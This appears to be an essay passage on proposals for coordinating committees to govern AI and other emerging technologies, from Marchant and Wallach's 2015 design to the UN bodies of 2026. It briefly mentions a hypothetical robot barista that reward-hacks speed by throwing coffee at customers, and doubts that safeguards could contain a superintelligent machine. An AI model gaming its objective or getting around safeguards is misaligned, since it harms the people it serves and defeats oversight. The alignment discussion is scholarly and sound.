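A committee without legal powers depends on influence, which requires credibility, but credibility comes partly from having influence. Marchant and Wallach admit this circularity but think a committee could build both over time, especially if it starts early in a technology's development. They also expect companies to take part out of self-interest, because it would help them to know which uses of a technology the public is likely to accept. They suggest that respected people retired from leading positions in industry, government, the military or academia get the committee started as a personal mission.

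The book calls such leaders "accomplished elders", and Pauwels pointed out that Wallach does not specify their exact qualifications. The article's mention of retired leaders narrows this down a little, but a former chief executive whom companies consider impartial may not seem so to environmental groups. In his Technology Liberation Front review, Thierer warned that the loudest opponents of a technology could dominate the committee and gain a "heckler's veto" over the technology, or that established companies could capture the committee by filling its seats. Marchant and Wallach propose a steering committee with members from all the interested groups. That would help, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets.

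### Funding

Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the hardest problem, and they gave four possible sources. A legislature could pay, perhaps for a pilot, or a private foundation could. Government and industry could share the cost, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the auto industry do for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Companies could also pay membership fees. ICON relied mainly on fees of $50,000 a year from its industry members, which made some nongovernmental organizations reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach therefore advised against depending on industry alone, unless neutral experts controlled the money, as they had for some of the cellphone industry's safety research.

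Sharing the cost seems the best of these, since neither side can easily dismiss the institute as belonging to the other. But it requires an agency responsible for the subject, and Marchant and Wallach wrote in 2015 that no regulatory agency had jurisdiction over the risks of AI. Foundation money avoids that difficulty but may not last. The two Pew-backed projects they cite as precedents, on food biotechnology and nanotechnology, each ran for about six years, which is short for a body that should follow a technology as it develops. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was still asking who would fund a committee and how it would choose its staff.

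### One more body in the crowd

Thierer also asked how anyone would know which committee was the definitive one for a technology. This is a serious problem because a coordinating committee is as easy to start as a soft-law program. Marchant and Wallach acknowledge that having several coordinators for one technology would defeat the purpose, but they offer no way to prevent it.

Their 2018 paper addresses the related worry that existing organizations will see the committee as a rival and stay away. They answer that the committee must support these organizations' work and offer services they can't provide for themselves. For example, it could bring a research center's recommendations to policymakers and companies that can act on them. Such services are a good reason to join a committee, but they don't help an organization choose between two committees.

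Thierer thought US agencies had already developed something like a "quasi-GCC". The Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had brought interested parties together to write codes of conduct for technologies such as biometrics and online advertising. He did not oppose the committees, but was unsure how much they would add. In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) suggested that the NTIA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology form a standing committee on AI that would convene interested parties as needed.

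Existing agencies have budgets and an official role, so his plan would largely avoid the problems of money and authority. But a committee of government agencies is badly placed to criticize gaps in the government's own oversight. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues argue in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (2024) that the need for coordination is strongest outside government. They mention GCCs as one option, alongside observatories and coalitions of interested groups, but leave open how a coordinating body should be structured and funded.

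### Threats and enforcement

The committee has to avoid regulation where it can, but its mandate allows regulation as a last resort, and Marchant and Wallach want it to use that prospect as a threat. It could warn an industry that if the industry fails to govern itself, the committee will propose laws that are likely to be more bureaucratic and less adaptive. Legislators may take a request for a law more seriously when it comes from a committee that rarely makes one.

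But only a legislature can carry out the threat, and legislatures move slowly. Thierer wrote in 2022 that Congress had increasingly become a "nonactor" on technology policy. A company that agrees with him has little reason to fear the committee.

Without such a threat, soft law may have no force. Marchant observes that only the "good guys" comply, and that some companies adopt a code just to look responsible. The 2018 paper therefore lists ways to enforce soft law indirectly, through institutions that already have power over companies.

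In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has come to treat a company's failure to keep its public commitments as deceptive. If a GCC promoted a code of practice for AI, the commission could pursue companies that adopted the code and then broke it. Courts can also use a private standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In an injury lawsuit, following the standard would give the company a partial defense, and ignoring it would count against the company. Wallach and Marchant expect a standard to carry more weight in court if a GCC has endorsed it.

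Customers can also apply pressure. Many governments and large companies buy only from suppliers that meet certain standards, such as ISO 9000, so a firm that doesn't meet them loses access to large markets. Liability insurers learned from asbestos that they cannot afford to cover unknown and potentially unlimited harms. They have increasingly required companies that handle nanomaterials to run a risk management program, which often includes a commitment to a voluntary code. Journals could refuse to publish research that violates a code, and funders could refuse to pay for it.

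Some of these measures reach further than others. The Federal Trade Commission can hold a company only to promises it has made, so a cautious company has reason to promise little. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt. Customers and insurers can influence even companies that have signed nothing, because nearly every company needs sales and most need insurance. These measures don't fully answer Thierer's worry about "global innovation arbitrage", in which developers move to countries with looser rules, although an international insurer or customer could apply the same conditions abroad.

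In the Arizona State research, credible indirect enforcement was one of two factors that made soft law more effective, along with a perception that the program was legitimate. This is evidence for indirect enforcement rather than for the committee, since insurers imposed their conditions on nanotechnology companies without one. But with hundreds of codes available, each insurer, customer and journal might choose a different one. A committee could be most useful in getting them to enforce the same code.

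To settle the remaining doubts, Marchant and Wallach recommended a pilot committee in a field with few oversight bodies and no entrenched opponents, such as AI and robotics or synthetic biology. The pilot could show how to choose members and pay for staff, but it would leave open whether a committee could help with a technology as divisive as genetically modified crops.

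## Attempts to build a coordinating body for AI

Wallach's attempts to start a committee for AI grew out of workshops he organized after the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. The conference dealt mainly with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines about as capable as people in all areas. It largely left out machine ethics, resilience engineering and the study of normal accidents. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the workshops' draft final report by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, says that the organizers apparently knew little about these fields or gave them low priority.

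The computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell applied for the grant with Wallach, and Marchant joined them as a fourth co-chair. The Hastings Center then held three two-day workshops, with 20 to 25 people at each. The series began in autumn 2015 according to the report's introduction, but Russell dates the first workshop to April 2016. The last was in spring 2018. The participants included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Facebook's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

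### Machine ethics meets value alignment

The AI researchers tended to think that ethicists made the problem too complicated, and the ethicists found the researchers' methods simplistic. Shannon Vallor describes the dispute in her chapter of the report. One example is a robot barista that learns to serve coffee faster and faster, and ends up throwing it in customers' faces because that is the quickest way. Researchers on value alignment concluded from such cases that machines must get better at learning what people want. They favored inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behavior.

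The ethicists answered that people often behave badly, so somebody would have to choose the examples carefully. Even good behavior does not reveal the reasons for it. In Vallor's account, a machine that has learned only the pattern cannot explain its intentions, answer for the results or negotiate when values conflict. She also acknowledges weaknesses in machine ethics. A rule against lying fails when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, and a machine with its own ethical judgment might revise its ethics in ways that harm us.

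Russell's chapter describes a version of the learning approach that his group developed. The machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It therefore has reason to ask permission, to act cautiously when guidance is unclear and to let the person switch it off, because an attempt to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood her. Russell writes that, under certain assumptions, a machine that follows the best strategy will benefit the person on average.

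Russell sees little point in making machines virtuous. Suppose two people each give a dollar to a homeless woman, one by reflex and the other out of sympathy. We may value the sympathy, but if both givers were machines without any experience, Russell thinks the difference would not matter. This is a good reply to anyone who values a machine's reasoning for its own sake, but it does not answer Vallor's practical objection that a machine without reasons will behave worse in situations unlike those it has observed, a prediction that experiments could test.

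Russell credited the workshops with showing him how much his approach needed from the social sciences. A machine should not infer from a chess player's blunder that she wants to lose. Kahneman had argued that the self who lives through an experience and the self who remembers it may disagree about whether it was worth having, and it is unclear which of them a machine should serve. A machine might also satisfy people's preferences by changing them, as Russell thought social media algorithms already did.

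The participants also disagreed about whether to focus on present systems or on AGI. Russell asked whether even a ten percent chance of superintelligence within fifty years was not enough to justify starting work on its safety. Everyone at that workshop agreed that the possibility deserved serious attention, but they disagreed about how much to spend and whether research on present systems would help. Some doubted that it would, because a superintelligent machine could get around any safeguard. Others replied that solutions to present problems would determine how later machines are built. For example, if nobody could make deep learning explainable, society might reject it for critical uses, and engineers would have to build on something else. This has not happened so far, and companies still build their most capable models with deep learning.

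Wallach and colleagues admit that algorithmic bias and transparency received little or no attention in Puerto Rico or at the first workshop, though both had become central concerns within two years. This is awkward for Wallach's larger plan, because a GCC is supposed to find such gaps. Even an eminent group will probably miss problems that none of its members has had to deal with.

The report makes large claims for the workshops, including "a catalytic and seminal role" in early work across disciplines, but it also says that their influence is "impossible to measure". The second statement is better supported. The clearest result, though small, is that a discussion of children and AI at the third workshop helped inspire a joint initiative of UNICEF and the World Economic Forum.

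### From an American committee to a world congress

In spring 2016 Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, who had come to the first workshop from the World Economic Forum, started a project to build global infrastructure for governing AI and robotics. Marchant and Wallach had designed the GCC for the United States, but the new project would begin with an international committee alongside national or regional ones, such as one for the Arab countries. Wallach and Marchant argued in 2018 that only an international body could settle some questions, such as whether to restrict autonomous weapons. Countries too poor to write their own standards could also adopt the practices it recommended.

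Wallach and Marchant wanted a congress in a neutral country to found the committee and draft guidelines for AI systems whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. The guidelines would specify which systems need not be transparent, what tests the risky ones must pass, and where nobody should use them. The subjects the first workshop had overlooked were now at the top of the agenda. In the longer version of their paper in the Hastings report, they also asked companies to set up technology review boards, which would plan for the worst cases and settle in advance who is responsible for a failure. Since companies can easily ignore such boards, an AI ethics officer would take the boards' concerns to the directors.

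At the third workshop Wallach suggested holding the congress in 2020 or 2021. The other participants all found this too slow and asked for one within a year if possible. In September 2018, 70 representatives of companies and other organizations met in New York and endorsed November 2019. The congress was then postponed to April 16–18, 2020, at the National Museum in Prague, according to GoodAI's account of a preparatory meeting, *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020). Six weeks before the opening, the pandemic forced another postponement. The organizers next aimed for May 2021, as World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)* recounts, but settled for a much reduced congress of two online sessions that spring, about when Wallach had first suggested.

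In *Catalyzing Cooperation*, Carnegie Council's transcript of the first session, Wallach said the organizers had never imagined their congress had legislative authority. He complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful decide who speaks for everyone else. He also regretted that the speakers could only give presentations, when the plan had been to sit together and work out how to proceed.

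In their history on the ICGAI website, the organizers name a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI as the main result. The proposal came from a preparatory workshop at Stanford of 20 to 25 experts, including people from governments, Microsoft and Google. They assumed that many organizations would continue to govern AI, and proposed a mechanism to help those organizations cooperate and to give a voice to people who are affected by AI but have little say over it. Wallach connected this with the idea that each group should elect its own representatives. Elections would decide who represents a group, but not how many seats it gets.

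Wallach said that the thinking behind the network had "fed into" the work of a UN panel on digital cooperation, which by his account recommended an advisory body on AI. The panel reported in 2019, before the Stanford workshop in early 2020, so the finished proposal cannot have influenced the report, though earlier versions of the idea could have. The two efforts were connected at least through Amandeep Singh Gill, who helped direct the panel's secretariat and is on the Hastings list of participants. In their history, the organizers claim only that they contributed to consultations on the advisory body, which establishes that they took part but not that they changed anything.

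### The G20 committee and the observatory

The most ambitious version of the committee dates from 2020. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach for that year's G20 meetings in Saudi Arabia, proposed a permanent committee that would convene heads of state and government along with important people from outside government. Advisory and working groups would support it, and an observatory would give early warning of new risks. The committee would have no direct enforcement power and would not issue its own rules, but it could prepare and negotiate treaties, which goes far beyond anything Marchant and Wallach had suggested in 2015.

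Jelinek and colleagues saw that this might fail because the great powers were competing over AI, the G20 resisted reform, and large companies wanted to keep their informal access to the G20. So they suggested starting with a voluntary forum that would meet regularly and require no G20 reform. This forum was supposed to prepare for the committee, but it is much closer to the original GCC than the committee is.

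By 2023 Wallach was working on a different design. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen list tasks that international bodies could take on before governments agree on a treaty, such as certifying AI systems, drafting model laws and tracking how much computing power AI uses. Existing organizations would do much of this. For the rest, the paper calls for a Global AI Observatory, an idea from Geoff Mulgan and others. The observatory would keep a database of incidents, such as someone using AI to make a dangerous pathogen, maintain a registry of the systems with the largest social and economic effects, and publish an annual report. Kaspersen and Wallach sent the plan to the UN's technology envoy that September in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023).

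Unlike the 2015 committee, which would mainly have tracked governance programs, the observatory would mainly track AI systems. Kaspersen and Wallach's framework also includes a separate body with limited enforcement powers, which the soft-law paper says would need a treaty. The framework gives companies no final say over norms, whereas the 2015 committee would have tried to narrow differences among parties that included companies.

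None of these plans led to a working committee. In the Hastings report, Wallach and Marchant acknowledged that no country had set one up, but said this mattered less than the thinking their model encouraged, a standard the proposal could hardly fail to meet. Five years later, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen still listed the GCC and the global network as earlier proposals for something like the observatory. There is no sign that the G20 acted on the policy brief.

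A few retired leaders with a foundation grant could have started the committee proposed in 2015, while the G20 version needed agreement among competing governments. There were good reasons to enlarge the committee, since AI companies work across borders and a committee with no powerful members is easy to ignore. But enlarging it made it much slower to create, and Marchant and Wallach had proposed the GCC because existing institutions were too slow.

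### One institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international arrangements, especially in trade and the environment, to weigh the possible benefits and drawbacks of a single global institution for AI. They counted GCCs among the more decentralized options.

A central institution has more political power. The World Trade Organization is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Centralization also spares poorer states and citizens' groups the expense of attending many meetings, and it can prevent contradictory policies. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost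 three decades to amend the treaty. This is the kind of harm from poor coordination that Marchant and Wallach failed to show in nanotechnology. But a GCC could only have pointed out the contradiction, and governments would still have had to agree on the amendment.

Central institutions are also slow to build. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while the 125 parties to the round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Once an institution exists, lobbyists have a single target, and it may not adapt when the problem changes. It must also choose between strict rules, which keep powerful states away, and wide membership, which usually means weak rules. Cihon and colleagues warned that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would stand in the way of better ones.

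The original GCC has too little power to pose most of these dangers or to offer many of the benefits. The G20 committee would have had more political weight, but it would have been harder to set up and would have left most countries outside, with only a right to be consulted. Jelinek and colleagues cite Cihon and colleagues in arguing for a stronger G20, but Cihon and colleagues had not endorsed centralization. They advised first monitoring whether existing organizations contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results regularly. This monitoring is close to the GCC's main task, and an existing organization could take it on without waiting for heads of government.

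### What exists in 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged them "mostly powerless" but able to set the agenda. The panel's 40 experts began work in February 2026, according to The Stack. Its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its first report in Geneva that July (PassBlue, *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, 2026). They presented it at the first Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026).

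The panel resembles the proposed observatory, and the Dialogue resembles the forum that a GCC would provide. But a GCC would work with the parties year-round, and neither UN body is responsible for scoring governance programs or persuading insurers and customers to enforce the same code. The resemblance is also weak evidence that the GCC proposal influenced the UN bodies, because Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, as Cihon and colleagues note, and many people saw the UN's climate panel as a model.

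The UN bodies face the choice between wide membership and strict rules that Cihon and colleagues described. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, conceded in Geneva that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The US government rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to *Guterres Wants to Govern AI*, a commentary from UNA Boulder, a local UN association. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, calls instead for an international AI agency. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, asks whether the UN could become the central coordinating mechanism for AI. The coordinating role that Marchant and Wallach proposed therefore still seems to be unfilled.

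On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). So far this is only a request. A GCC would not have provided that kind of oversight.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a soft-law agreement. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, which would do part of the proposed observatory's work. But The Next Web noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A GCC could check in a year or two whether the signers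 had kept their promises.

Some American states have turned to hard law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Marchant wrote in his chapter of the Hastings report that soft law sometimes hardens into regulation, and he saw an early sign in a 2018 California resolution supporting a set of voluntary AI principles. The new laws fit that pattern, and they also count somewhat against the pacing problem, since California's took effect little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT. But requiring a company to publish its plans and report incidents is much easier than deciding how safe its models must be.

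A coordinator could also work on differences between the state laws. California allows developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York will allow 72 hours. A committee could have pointed this out while the bills were still drafts, though the companies' own lawyers could have done so too.
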